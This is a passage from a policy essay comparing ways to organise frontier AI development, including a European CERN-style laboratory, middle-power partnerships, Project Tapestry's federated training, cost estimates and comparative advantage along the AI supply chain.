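He suggests building up to this gradually. One company might commit 1% of its compute, a second would match it, and the first would then commit 3%. Alternatively, each could sign a contract that took effect only once enough others had signed. This would make the project easier to start, but it would have no commanding lead until the companies had handed over much of what makes them valuable, and until then they would still be competing with one another.

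Brundage leaves open how the companies would make money from the results and is unsure whether to exclude military work. Both gaps matter because profits and military advantage are the main reasons a company or a government might refuse to join.

### The European version

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, has called for a CERN for AI, and CFG's blueprint describes a possible design. The laboratory would focus mainly on general-purpose AI that people can trust, and at least a quarter of its resources would go to basic research on how models work and how to make them reliable. CFG wants it to be able to work at the frontier eventually, though not necessarily from the start. This makes it similar to the coalitions that aim to catch up with the leading labs, such as the one described in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced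 AI Development* (2025).

CFG asked The Good Lobby, a non-profit organisation, to compare six existing institutions. The best fit was a Joint Undertaking, a body that the EU can create for research under Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It can accept public and private money, include countries outside the EU, develop commercial products and set its own salaries. CFG doesn't recommend copying CERN's legal form. An intergovernmental organisation like CERN usually takes years to establish, while EuroHPC, the Joint Undertaking for supercomputers, was running ten months after it was proposed.

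The founding members would be countries from the EU and the wider European Economic Area, along with Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Full members would have votes and access to the most sensitive work. Partial members would pay much less and take part only in work with lower security requirements. Government representatives would make up the board, and companies would advise it. Members could suspend or expel a country that passed on technology without permission, but doing so would not recover weights the country had already copied.

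Sensitive research would stay with in-house teams at a central site. Universities and companies across Europe would do much of the rest, in programmes lasting five to seven years. This lets more countries share the work without giving all of them the most dangerous models.

CFG also proposes that the laboratory release models according to their risk. It would publish the weights of safer models, license riskier ones to approved companies, and run the most dangerous ones itself and sell access to them. Other designs could borrow this arrangement, which is a partial answer to the commercial question that Brundage leaves open.

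CFG estimates that the first three years would cost €30 billion to €35 billion, including about €25 billion for data centres. The EU's existing "AI Factories" programme capped compute spending at €400 million per factory, enough for about 5,000 advanced chips. CFG's budget is far larger, but its yearly average is only about a twentieth of Amazon's planned capital spending for 2026. CFG replies that the Chinese lab DeepSeek succeeded with relatively few resources. Kaplan's emphasis on better algorithms supports this only partly, because testing them still takes plenty of compute.

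Hiring could be as hard as funding. Auditors found that EuroHPC recruited only 21 more people in 2023, for a total of 36, and EuroHPC blamed a shortage of specialists and of administrative staff. CFG argues that its new laboratory could avoid some of this difficulty by rejecting the restrictive employment rules that EuroHPC chose. It would still compete with frontier labs that offer more chips and often much higher pay.

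MAGIC's ban would remove that competition within its member countries, but it could not make researchers join. Some might leave the field or move to a country outside the treaty. Brundage would bring in the companies with their staff. Bostrom would leave the work with the companies, which he considers especially practical if AGI is close.

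## Partnerships of middle powers to build their own frontier models

A partnership of middle powers could go ahead without the United States or China, both of which MAGIC would need. Middle powers, such as Canada, Germany, Japan and South Korea, are countries with wealth and research strength but no leading frontier lab. They would pool money, chips and researchers to build jointly owned models, while everyone else could continue developing AI as before.

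CFG's European laboratory could grow into such a partnership. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's November 2025 blueprint focuses more directly on frontier models. The blueprint's 29 contributors, who include the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, work at institutes in Britain, Canada, France, Germany, South Korea and elsewhere.

### Dependency or weakness

The Oxford group thinks that countries without frontier AI have two bad options. The first is to depend on American or Chinese models. The supplier could then copy their sensitive data, cut off the service or keep the best models for itself, and its values would shape every product that other countries built on those models. Public services are especially exposed because citizens can't opt out of services like tax collection the way a company can change supplier. The second option is to limit their use of foreign AI, which would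 avoid dependency but could leave them behind economically and militarily.

The first danger became less hypothetical in June 2026, when US export controls took Anthropic's two best models off the market for 19 days. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), the government had only ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals, but the company couldn't check users' nationality in real time. In *The Moonshot* (2026), the policy researcher Anton Leicht argues that the government was focused on domestic cybersecurity and had barely considered its allies. Access can therefore stop without warning, though nobody yet knows whether the United States would withhold it for long.

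The obvious alternative is to download open-weight models. The Oxford group replies that some licences restrict military use and that governments will probably stop labs from publishing weights once the models become dangerous enough. Countries that relied on these models would also run their economies on weaker tools while the leaders earned money to pay for the next advance. But governments had not stopped labs from publishing weights by December 2026, when the best Chinese open-weight model was still only about three months behind the frontier. As long as that continues, it is hard to justify spending billions on another general-purpose model.

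### What the Oxford blueprint would pool

The blueprint names no founding members. It describes candidates as countries with engineers, data and computing power but too little of each to stay at the frontier alone. They would start far behind the United States and China in computing power. In October 2025, the computing clusters Epoch AI had recorded in the United States were equivalent to 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Those in China were equivalent to 231,000, and those in the G7 countries other than the United States to a combined 79,000.

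The Oxford group expected European facilities to close part of this gap. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer already had 24,000 chips, and France was due to open another large machine in 2026. Five "gigafactories", very large data centres for AI, were each to have more than 100,000 chips by 2027. The group projected these costs by extending past trends:

| Year | One leading training run | One leading computing cluster |
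|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $0.5 billion | $3.0 billion |
| 2026 | $1.1 billion | $5.7 billion |
| 2027 | $2.8 billion | $10.8 billion |
| 2028 | $6.6 billion | $20.6 billion |

A lab needs several training runs and many experiments a year, so its annual budget would be higher than these figures. The group also warns that the method is unreliable. Anthropic's chief executive had expected training runs to cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026.

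Pooling funds makes sense because a model costs the same to train whether one country uses it or twenty do, although the cost of running it grows with the number of users. Members could also share the expense of data that experts have checked and labelled, which the leading labs pay for privately.

On talent, the group points out that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from or work in a country other than the United States and China. It hopes to "call home" many of them with good salaries and a responsible mission. But the figure includes people who left their home country decades ago, and citations reflect past work, so it is weak evidence of how many would move.

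The partnership would have a few core sites, fewer than it has members, so that researchers could work side by side. Countries could contribute money, chips, data or people and receive licences in return. Governments would supervise, but appointed managers would run the work without waiting for consensus on each decision. The blueprint doesn't settle how members would vote. It includes a warning that latecomers will face higher costs, but no dated timetable.

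### The feasibility claim in 2026

The Oxford group claims that middle powers could probably produce frontier models within a few years using computing power they have, plan or could soon get. This looks right for a single training run. According to Kaplan's figures, most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and about 14,500 H100s could complete that many in 100 days. The Jupiter supercomputer alone could do it in about 60 days if its chips perform like H100s and its other users gave it up for that time.

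But the final run is a small part of the work. Leicht lists three larger demands on computing power: experiments, training at scale before and after the base model exists, and running the lab's own coding agents. A partnership would need far more computing power than Jupiter has for these, and the gigafactories are late. Brookings reports that the European Commission only opened the tender for up to seven sites in July 2026, and that the first should start operating around mid-2028.

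The funding is also modest. The tender offers up to €10 billion of public money and is meant to attract at least €20 billion from investors. The total, about $35 billion, is roughly a twentieth of the more than $700 billion that Brookings expects five American companies to spend on capital investment in 2026 alone. According to Leicht, Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month to rent one cluster from Elon Musk's xAI. The European total would cover that rent for about 28 months.

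The group doesn't think middle powers need to match American spending, because better methods could make up part of the difference, as they did for the Chinese lab DeepSeek and France's Mistral. It acknowledges that both were behind the frontier. A partnership could probably build a good model with the resources now in sight, but staying at the frontier through several generations would take much more.

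### Airbus for AI

*Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) bases its plan on the European aircraft maker, which governments set up to compete with Boeing and McDonnell Douglas. France did the avionics and final assembly, Germany the fuselages, Britain the wings and Spain the tails. Dividing the work by national share kept each government committed, but under such a system a country may keep a job that another could do more cheaply, and parts from different factories may not fit. On the A380, wiring from Hamburg was too short for the airframe in Toulouse, partly because the two sites used different versions of the same design software. The aircraft was about two years late.

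Tan and colleagues propose avoiding some of this by sharing pre-training and selling one product through one company. National bodies would then adapt the model to their countries' languages and run it locally. They name ten possible members, including Canada, Japan, Singapore and Switzerland, but would start with four labs. The company would first sell existing open models, because winning customers may be harder than training a model. In July 2025, Mistral's chatbot had less than 4% of the market even in France.

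Brookings compares Airbus with Gaia-X, a European project to connect cloud and data services. Airbus had its own balance sheet, responsibility for delivering aircraft and binding orders from its first customers. Gaia-X had a standards association and little capital, and after years of pilot projects it had produced no rival to the American cloud companies. An AI partnership could easily end up like Gaia-X if its members agreed on principles before deciding who had to deliver a model.

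### Project Tapestry

One consortium has already begun training models across borders. The AI Alliance, a nonprofit coalition of more than 200 organisations, launched Project Tapestry in April 2026 with Yann LeCun, another pioneer of deep learning, as its chief science adviser. About 30 researchers and partners planned the work in Paris on 7 and 8 May. AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report* (2026) describes a cycle:

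1. Each participating site, or node, receives a copy of a shared base model.
2. It continues training the model on its own data, which stays at the site.
3. It sends back the changes to the weights.
4. A central team reviews the changes, merges them into the base model and can reverse any that cause problems.
5. The nodes receive the improved model and start again.

A node can also make and fully own a version for a particular language or industry. Christopher Nguyen, the chief architect, calls the principle "anti-capture". He wants the design itself to keep partners from losing what they have built if someone else changes strategy.

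Tapestry gives every partner a complete working model, whereas Forethought's plan encrypts and divides the weights. No single government could cut the others off from Tapestry's model, but the consortium also could not recall a dangerous one.

Keeping data at home doesn't fully protect it, because a model can memorise passages from its training data in its weights. In AI Alliance's *The Week AI Sovereignty Became an Engineering Discipline*, the engineer Dean Wampler lists this among the hard problems, along with uneven hardware and merging updates. One known technique can reduce this risk by limiting how much any single example changes the model.

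After the Paris meeting, the consortium still had to find money, set up a legal and governing structure, choose a starting model and show that the method worked. According to the AI Alliance, BharatGen, a publicly funded Indian AI developer, agreed in June to lead India's part. Monash University in Australia, Stony Brook University in New York and the companies Flower Labs and Aitomatic are also members. Nvidia and Japan's economy ministry had people at the workshop, but attending didn't commit them to anything.

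The demonstration came on 1 September 2026. AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* (2026) reports two trials at four sites in India, Australia and the United States, which exchanged weights and no training data. They found that:

- With the same total amount of training, merging half as often made the result about a third worse.
- The Indian site had faster equipment, finished first and used only a couple of updates from its Australian partner.
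- When one site lost its connection, the others kept training.
- Further training on cultural material changed how a model answered surveys about values, but did not significantly change its behaviour in open-ended use.

The first two results are a problem for a partnership of unequal countries. Sending weights between distant sites is slow, so merging rarely would suit them, and the best-equipped member may learn little from the rest. But these were small, early trials, and better merging methods may help. The next round, planned for September to November, was to include more sites and test how often they should merge. In October the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry Gains Momentum for Sovereign AI During UNGA Week* (2026) announced closer collaboration with India and Vietnam.

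Tapestry is still a long way from the frontier. According to the AI Alliance's technical site, *Project Tapestry*, the partners will begin with an existing open-weight model and move to their own once they have enough computing power and data. The roadmap schedules a small model trained from scratch for the end of 2026. A frontier-scale effort could follow from summer 2027, if the partners can find the chips, data and capital. So far they have shown that institutions can train a model together, which is much cheaper than training one that competes with Claude or GPT.

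### Leicht's price for catching up

Leicht estimates what a serious attempt would cost. His total is about $500 billion over four years:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced chips and their data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Payments to voters, industries and host regions | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Teams and technology from existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Rented computing power until the data centres open | $25 billion |
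| Electricity and power grids | $13 billion |
| Access to foreign AI agents | $3 billion |

He offers these figures only as order-of-magnitude estimates, and some are loose. For example, he allows $10 billion for 150 senior researchers, but at his own rate of $5 million to $8 million a year they would cost at most $4.8 billion. Chips make up most of the total cost anyway. The five gigafactories in the Oxford blueprint would supply about a sixth as many chips.

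Even this budget of $125 billion a year might not be enough. Meta may spend $145 billion in 2026, and its AI lab has struggled despite its wealth. xAI now rents computing power to a competitor. A partnership wouldn't need to serve billions of users at first, so it could put more of its chips into research than such firms can. But it would have to recruit people who had already turned down other rich companies, and it couldn't offer them shares in a promising business.

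Until the partnership had good AI agents of its own, it would also have to catch up using weaker ones than its rivals use. Agents now do much of the coding in frontier labs, and Leicht notes that Anthropic restricts the use of its most advanced models for building competing ones.

He thinks the EU, Canada and Australia are the most likely founders. Britain, Japan and South Korea have more to offer than most, but he doubts they could be relied on to join, because they depend on American security guarantees. Washington could draw members away one at a time by offering data centres or exemptions from export controls. He therefore proposes that members irreversibly commit most of their money and equipment. The partnership would also depend on American chips, although its members make equipment and materials that the United States needs.

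Middle powers that build their own frontier models risk American pressure. Japan, South Korea and the EU have all joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains. Reuters reported in August 2026 that the State Department had drafted a letter describing membership as incompatible with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with Washington's. Brookings thinks the wording is broad enough to cover a middle-power project, though its immediate target was a Chinese-led organisation. It is unclear whether Washington sent the letter.

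The sharpest disagreement is over what a partnership would gain if it missed the frontier. The Oxford group says the investment is not all-or-nothing, because members would still have data centres, trained people and more bargaining power. Leicht thinks a follower solves the wrong problem. If the United States restricts access to its best models, a follower can't learn from them and its own model won't be good enough. If the United States keeps them available, importing them is cheaper.

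That argument doesn't cover occasional interruptions in access. A country that lost Claude for 19 days would have benefited from a model a few months behind the frontier. But an existing open-weight model running on domestic chips would meet that need for a tiny fraction of $500 billion. So Leicht is probably right that building a new model that trails the frontier is poor value, as long as good open models remain available. He doesn't expect governments to pay for the full project, and for now he prefers agreements that secure access to American AI.

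### Brookings' narrower plan

Brookings also advises against trying to match the United States or China at every level, from minerals and chips to models and applications. Drawing on the experience of India and the United Arab Emirates, Joshi (2026) similarly concludes in *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* that complete independence is unrealistic for most countries, but that they need not rely wholly on either power.

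Under what Brookings calls "modular sovereignty", countries would share what needs scale, which could include large training runs, and keep control of how they use the results. They would concentrate on AI for factories, hospitals, railways and power grids. China is already strong in this area and accounted for 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, so these countries would compete for customers who care more about security and legal control than price.

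Japan has a possible starting point in Noetra, a project with 44 investors that is developing models for robots and other machines. It plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips and have its first broad model around 2028. South Korea produced eight notable AI models in 2025, by its government's count, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China.

The best part of the plan is about customers. Public bodies in the EU buy roughly €2 trillion of goods, services and works a year. Committing 1% of that to the partnership's products would bring in €20 billion a year in orders, twice the public money on offer for all the gigafactories. Trade rules limit such favouritism, and buyers might get worse products, but orders would give the developers a reason to make something people use.

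Brookings' plan would still need several hundred billion dollars over several years, while existing European and national programmes can plausibly supply tens of billions. Its advantage over Leicht's project is that a country could stop halfway and still have working systems in its factories and hospitals.

### Another developer in the race

The Oxford group expects the partnership to encourage a "race-to-the-top". Researchers are scarce and many care about safety, so a responsible project could attract them and push other labs to improve. The partnership would also have no shareholders demanding quick profits. The argument depends on researchers choosing safety over pay and computing power. The group also doesn't discuss the pressure that another strong competitor would put on existing labs.

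That pressure would depend on how close the partnership came to the frontier. A project a year behind the leaders would hardly affect their decisions, but one at the frontier would give them another reason not to pause. Any agreement to slow down would then need the partnership's consent too. Its member governments might be more willing than a private company to sign such an agreement, and having their own model would give them more influence over the terms.

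They would also have spent heavily on catching up. In Leicht's version, falling behind makes the project pointless, so its managers would find it very hard to delay a model over an uncertain safety test. Hiring from American labs would also spread those labs' methods. Brookings' focus on industrial systems would add less to the race, unless the shared training runs grew into an attempt to build frontier models.

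## Comparative advantage among labs and countries

Brookings' advice that middle powers concentrate on industrial AI relies on comparative advantage. A party has a comparative advantage in a task if it would give up less of its other work to do the task than anyone else would, even if someone else does the task better. Comparative advantage is the main economic argument for dividing AI development among partners, whether they are labs or countries.

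### An invented example

Suppose Lab A needs one month to reach a training milestone and two months to build a suite of safety tests, while Lab B needs three months for either. (The numbers are invented.) Although A is faster at both, B should build the tests, because A gives up two milestones for each suite it builds and B gives up only one.

If each lab has 12 months and needs two test suites, the results are:

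| Arrangement | Lab A ends with | Lab B ends with | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each works alone | 8 milestones, 2 suites | 2 milestones, 2 suites | 10 milestones, 4 suites |
| A only trains, B only tests, no exchange | 12 milestones | 4 suites | 12 milestones, 4 suites |
| The same, but A swaps 3 milestones for 2 suites | 9 milestones, 2 suites | 3 milestones, 2 suites | 12 milestones, 4 suites |

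Both labs gain a milestone without working longer. They could trade at any rate between one and two milestones per suite. Below one, B would do better to train its own models, and above two, A would do better to write its own tests.

The labs gain from specialising because their opportunity costs differ, not because one is faster. If B needed three months for a milestone and six for a suite, each lab would give up two milestones to build a suite, and neither would gain by specialising. Two labs with similar staff, chips and methods therefore have less to gain from dividing the work than a lab and a chipmaker do.

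The exchange also requires tasks that the labs can do separately. If testers and trainers had to consult every day, the delays could use up the extra milestones. The labs must also be able to trade the results. A test suite is easy to hand over, but sharing a training milestone means sharing a better model, and A may prefer to offer money or limited access instead. Finally, the labs must trust each other. A needs to know that B will test honestly and won't copy the model, and B needs to know that A will deliver what it promised.

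Another problem is that comparative advantage changes with practice. If B only writes tests, it won't learn to train models. A country that fears depending on foreign AI might accept slower progress now to learn. This is the usual argument for protecting a young industry, and it's reasonable only if the country can eventually catch up.

### The links in the chain

The organisations best at making chips are mostly not the ones best at training models, and some kinds of work are much easier to hand over than others:

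| Link | Who is strong | How easily it separates |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography | ASML in the Netherlands | Very easily, since the buyer receives a machine |
| Chips | American designers, with makers in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States | Easily |
| Power and data centres | American cloud companies and SpaceX, with possible hosts in many countries | Easily for running models, less so for a single training run |
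| Pre-training | A few American labs, with Chinese labs months behind | Poorly |
| Post-training | The same labs, and others working on open-weight models | Partly, if the owner gives access to the model |
| Specialist data | Hospitals, manufacturers and public bodies | Fairly easily, if the data can stay where it is |
| Testing | Labs, government institutes and outside experts | Fairly easily, if testers get enough access |
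| Deployment | Labs, cloud companies, consultancies and local firms | Easily |

### Lithography and chips

Lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. Only ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines needed for the most advanced chips. Each machine has more than 100,000 components, according to Works in Progress' *The world’s most complex machine* (2026), and other companies make almost all of them. ASML's *Strategic report* counts 5,100 suppliers in 2025.

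ASML began by buying parts from other companies because it lacked the money and expertise to build everything itself. Its Japanese rivals, Nikon and Canon, made far more in-house. German engineers warned ASML that it would lose control, but the approach led ASML to design its machines as separate modules, which engineers could quickly repair in a customer's factory. That helped persuade IBM to buy ASML's 1991 machine, even though Nikon's was more precise.

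The early research on EUV also divided well among three American national laboratories. Livermore worked on mirrors and optics, Sandia on the light source and Berkeley on test equipment. After budget cuts threatened the work in 1996, the chipmaker Intel organised a consortium to continue it. The consortium invested more than $270 million over six years, and its members got the right to buy the resulting tools first.

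The consortium kept Nikon and Canon out but admitted ASML, which promised to set up a research centre in the United States and to use 55% American components in machines sold there. Nobody enforced the rule on components. In 2001 ASML bought the only other equipment maker in the group, so only ASML could commercialise the results. American research therefore helped a Dutch company gain a monopoly. CSET's *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* similarly contrasts monopolised tools with a global research community and supply chain. An AI consortium could divide its research just as successfully and still leave one member with the valuable product, so its members should settle ownership before the work starts.

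Finishing the machine also took more than dividing the work. ASML had to make EUV reliable enough for mass production, and its engineers worked so closely with engineers at its customer TSMC that a TSMC director called them "one team". EUV became a commercial success only in 2018, more than 20 years after the consortium began.

Chipmaking is divided among a few companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) covers the four leading American chip designers, Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. TSMC makes the parts of their chips that do the calculations and joins them to memory from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron. From late 2024 to early 2025, the main bottleneck was TSMC's capacity to join the parts. Memory then became the bottleneck, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines,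 including the ASML machines.

The supply-chain bottleneck has moved from Taiwan to memory makers, which gives South Korea, home to SK Hynix and Samsung, more bargaining power than its own AI models alone would. But that shift took only about a year, so a treaty that fixed each country's votes by its current place in the supply chain could soon be out of date.

All these companies already cooperate through ordinary contracts and shareholdings. In 2012, for example, ASML sold a 23% stake to Intel, TSMC and Samsung to help pay for EUV. Neither a consortium of governments nor a single project would add much to this part of the supply chain, except perhaps protection against export bans and a guaranteed place in the queue.

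### Power, data centres and renting from rivals

The companies that own the most AI chips are not always the ones that use them to build frontier models. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest American cloud and internet companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google alone owned about a quarter, equivalent to around five million Nvidia H100 chips. Chinese companies owned just over 5%. That figure excludes smuggled chips and computing power they rent abroad, but Epoch AI doubts that smuggling comes close to filling the gap.

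Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five American developers were using in December 2025, whoever owned it:

| Developer | H100 equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
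| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The five labs together used about 6.1 million. If Google's five million is a quarter of the world total, that total is about 20 million, and the five labs used roughly 30% of it. This fits an Epoch AI estimate that the top labs probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. Google DeepMind used about a third as much compute as its parent company owned. Google also runs other services on its chips and rents some out, including to Anthropic.

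OpenAI and Anthropic specialise in models and own very little hardware, leaving most of the building to others. Anthropic has gone furthest in buying from competitors. In May 2026 it agreed to use all the computing power at Colossus 1, a Tennessee data centre owned by SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which had acquired his AI lab xAI in February. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* puts the site at more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. If each counts as one H100, that is about 18% of the computing power Anthropic was using five months earlier. The lease runs until May 2029 and will cost more than $40 billion, according to CIO&Leader's *Anthropic leases Musk’s Colossus Data Center for over US $40 Billion*.

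SpaceX had struggled to use the site for its own Grok models. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, cites a Bloomberg report that communication delays and mismatched chips made it hard to connect Colossus 1 to the company's other data centres. Tom's Hardware reports that the mixture of chips was inefficient for training Grok but suited Anthropic, which wanted to run finished models for its customers. SpaceX gave up relatively little by renting out the site, while Anthropic had been limiting its customers' use at busy times. This resembles the invented example, with a data centre in place of the test suite.

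Renting out computing power has also become a large business. SpaceX's AI division earned $7.56 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 52% of the company's revenue, though that figure includes Grok and other products as well as rent (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*). In November, *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported Musk's warning that renting out computing power might be more profitable than developing new AI. Alderson (2026), in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*, thinks the company may have a real advantage in building data centres, but he also points to the general shortage of compute and to SpaceX's wish to look attractive before it sold shares to the public.

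The deal shows that rivals who don't much trust each other can still trade if the service is easy to define and the price is high enough. Anthropic accepts some risk by running its models in a competitor's building, but it spreads that risk by also buying from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* shows the scale of these purchases.

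Countries can specialise here too. Leicht suggests Australia, Canada and Norway as hosts for data centres, and sees spare capacity in the nuclear-powered grids of France and Finland. He would choose some hosts because they can build quickly and others because they have room for very large sites. China has the engineers and the electricity but fewer good chips. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that a large Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has only 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's newer site and the largest in the world.

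### Why pre-training favours one organisation

During a training run, the chips must constantly exchange updates to the same weights. Long distances slow this exchange, and a slow chip can hold up faster ones. The trouble at Colossus 1 and the losses from infrequent merging in Project Tapestry's trials are both signs of this. Anthropic trains and runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, so one lab can use several kinds of hardware, though it may not mix them in a single run.

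The size of a training run is a weaker reason to concentrate compute than it first appears. By Kaplan's figures, less than 1% of the compute OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 could have trained a typical 2026 Claude model in 100 days. Epoch AI reports that about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to serving customers, and that most of its research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. Different sites can run different experiments, so a lab doesn't need all its chips in one place.

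The researchers are harder to divide, because they choose each experiment in light of the last and much of what they know is practical skill that they never write down. Even Leicht, whose plan has a consortium of governments pay for a frontier model, would give the work to one organisation run like a private company because, he argues, no other structure has yet produced frontier models. The organisation would absorb teams from firms such as Mistral and Cohere but not keep those firms' structures. Each government would appoint a senior "czar" to deal with the project, but the czars would stay out of technical decisions.

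Secrecy is the other reason not to split pre-training among partners. ASML can sell a machine without teaching the buyer to build one, but a partner who learns a training method can use it anywhere. The method is also hard to sell, because buyers can't judge its value without seeing it, and once they've seen it they no longer need to pay. Forethought lists weaker information security as a drawback of an international project compared with an American one, since more parties would be involved. It also expects that a monopoly would protect its weights more easily.

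Labs would learn most from each other if their methods were very different, but outsiders can't see how different they are. Their results suggest that they are converging in general ability. On Raschka's index, the best Chinese open-weight model is only about three months behind the frontier, although Chinese companies own little of the world's compute. Chips that Epoch AI couldn't count and distillation from stronger models may each explain part of this. Chinese models lag further behind in cyber skills, which suggests that labs differ more in particular abilities than in general ability. If so, they would gain more by trading specialised work, such as testing for cyberattacks, than by dividing up pre-training.

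All this is a good reason for one organisation to train each model, but not yet a reason for a country to have only one such organisation. Combining the five labs' compute would give them about 3.5 times what OpenAI used alone, a little less than Berg and Ho's estimate for pooling the whole country's chips. But the merged lab would still need to serve all five labs' customers, and it would lose the benefit of several teams trying different ideas.

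### The work after pre-training

Post-training would suit partners with skilled people but few chips. A country could teach a shared model its language, laws and school curriculum. It would need either the model's weights or a service that lets customers adjust the model without seeing the weights. The service is safer, but the model's owner could cut off access. Because post-training is growing more important, frontier labs also have a reason to keep the most valuable part of it to themselves.

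Organisations outside the AI labs have an advantage in specialist data. A hospital has patient records that no AI lab could produce, and a manufacturer knows why its machines fail. These organisations can let a developer train on their data at their own site, as Project Tapestry's members do. They can also invest in a developer. ASML invested €1.3 billion in the French lab Mistral in 2025 for a share of about 11%, and plans to use Mistral's models in its products, research and operations. The shareholding gives both companies a reason to discuss technical problems that they would be reluctant to describe to an ordinary supplier.

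Leicht would offer older industries a similar deal. Those that helped fund a middle-power project could get exclusive access to the model or versions adapted to their work. Such deals could bring in money and data, but too many exclusive rights would make the model less useful to everyone else.

Testing fits the invented example best. Some tests require secret government knowledge, for example about nuclear weapons, so officials may do them better than any lab. In other areas, labs know their models best, but outsiders' findings are more credible because outsiders don't profit from a release. Britain has an early lead because its government task force became the world's first AI safety institute. Leicht recommends that task force as a model for the czars' teams.

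Chipmaking has a useful precedent for testing among rivals. The Belgian research centre IMEC lets researchers try different companies' machines together under nearly realistic conditions while protecting each company's secrets. According to Works in Progress, TSMC became interested in ASML's EUV machine after seeing it there. A similar centre for AI could let approved testers question and probe several labs' models without copying the weights. It would need access well before release because labs use their models internally first.

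Deployment is the easiest stage to share. Consultancies, software firms and public bodies know their users, and they can switch models if a supplier raises its prices or disappears. Anthropic notes that customers in finance, health care and government often need models to run on computers in their own region, and its agreement with Amazon includes computing capacity in Asia and Europe. Countries without a frontier lab can therefore keep much of this work at home. But hosting the computers gives them little control over the model, which its owner can withdraw.

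### What the Human Genome Project divided

Coral's *We Need a Human Genome Project for Artificial Intelligence* proposes the Human Genome Project as a better model for AI than nuclear weapons. The project ran from 1990 to 2003 and set out to read the roughly three billion chemical letters of human DNA. Twenty centres in the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Japan and China did the sequencing.

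Scientists in the Human Genome Project could divide the work because DNA comes in long strings. They cut it into large overlapping fragments, mapped where each belonged and shared them out, often by chromosome. The Sanger Centre in Britain sequenced about a third of the total, and China contributed about 1%. Even a small centre could be useful, because a correctly read fragment was equally good whoever read it, and the overlaps showed how to join the fragments. In 1996 the centres agreed to publish new stretches of sequence within a day, so no partner could withhold its results to bargain for more.

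In 1998 the biologist Craig Venter started a private rival, Celera. It broke up the whole genome at once and relied on computers to put the pieces in order, which was faster but riskier. Celera planned to charge for access to its database. It could use everything the public centres published, but they could not freely use its results. The public project brought forward its first draft, and the two sides announced their drafts together in June 2000. The public centres published a much more complete version in 2003, two years earlier than originally planned.

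A consortium can therefore compete with a single company, at least when its work divides well and governments keep paying. It's less clear that one could do so in pre-training, because part of a model's weights are of little use without the rest, whereas biologists can use half a genome. The sequencing centres could also check one another's work against a single correct sequence, but there is no correct set of weights for a model.

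The better parallels in AI are shared datasets, collections of safety tests and research into how models work. Many institutions could produce these separately and publish most of them. A consortium that published its training methods every day would be in a worse position than the genome centres, because a private lab with more chips could use the methods immediately, add its own secrets and stay ahead.

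### One pre-training project and many companies

If pre-training favours concentration and most later work doesn't, a government could centralise only pre-training. A commenter suggested this in response to Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar's 2024 essay for Forethought on whether there should be one Western AGI project. A single "Pre-Training Project" would train the base models and check them for risks of global catastrophe. It could do only the post-training those two jobs required, including making AI agents for its own research.

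More than five companies would then adapt the models, combine them with tools, sell access and test them for particular uses. Only the project would be allowed to increase pre-training "effective compute" in the West, a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more chips. In terms of the invented example, the project would do the work that is hard to split, leaving the companies the work where knowledge of customers matters most.

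The main attraction is that the project would have less power than a monopoly that also sold AI to the world. It couldn't charge monopoly prices, shape the products for its own benefit, or use its profits and most advanced AI to lobby governments. The companies would compete for customers, but Western labs would no longer race each other in pre-training. The proposal accepts that competition with other countries would continue, and it leaves open whether the limits on the project would hold.

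The exception for AI research agents is the most worrying. A project that used its best models to improve its next ones could get far ahead of the companies without selling anything. Its staff would have the most capable AI in the West, and limits on commercial activity might do nothing to stop a government that wanted to misuse it. Inspectors would need to monitor how the project used its models internally, which is harder than checking whether it sold products.

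The companies would also need deep access to the models. If each received the weights, thieves would have more than five new targets. If the project kept the weights and let companies train them on its computers, it could see their work and favour some over others, so it would have to offer all of them the same terms, as regulators often require of electricity grid operators.

Post-training creates a further difficulty because the companies could compete to add new abilities to the same base model, perhaps including dangerous ones that the project hadn't tested for. Extending the project's monopoly to post-training would prevent that but remove most of the companies' role. The proposal looked better when pre-training produced most of a model's abilities. It might still work if the project retested the strongest adapted models and could stop their release, though this would also give it power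 over the companies' products.

### When trade, a consortium or a single project fits

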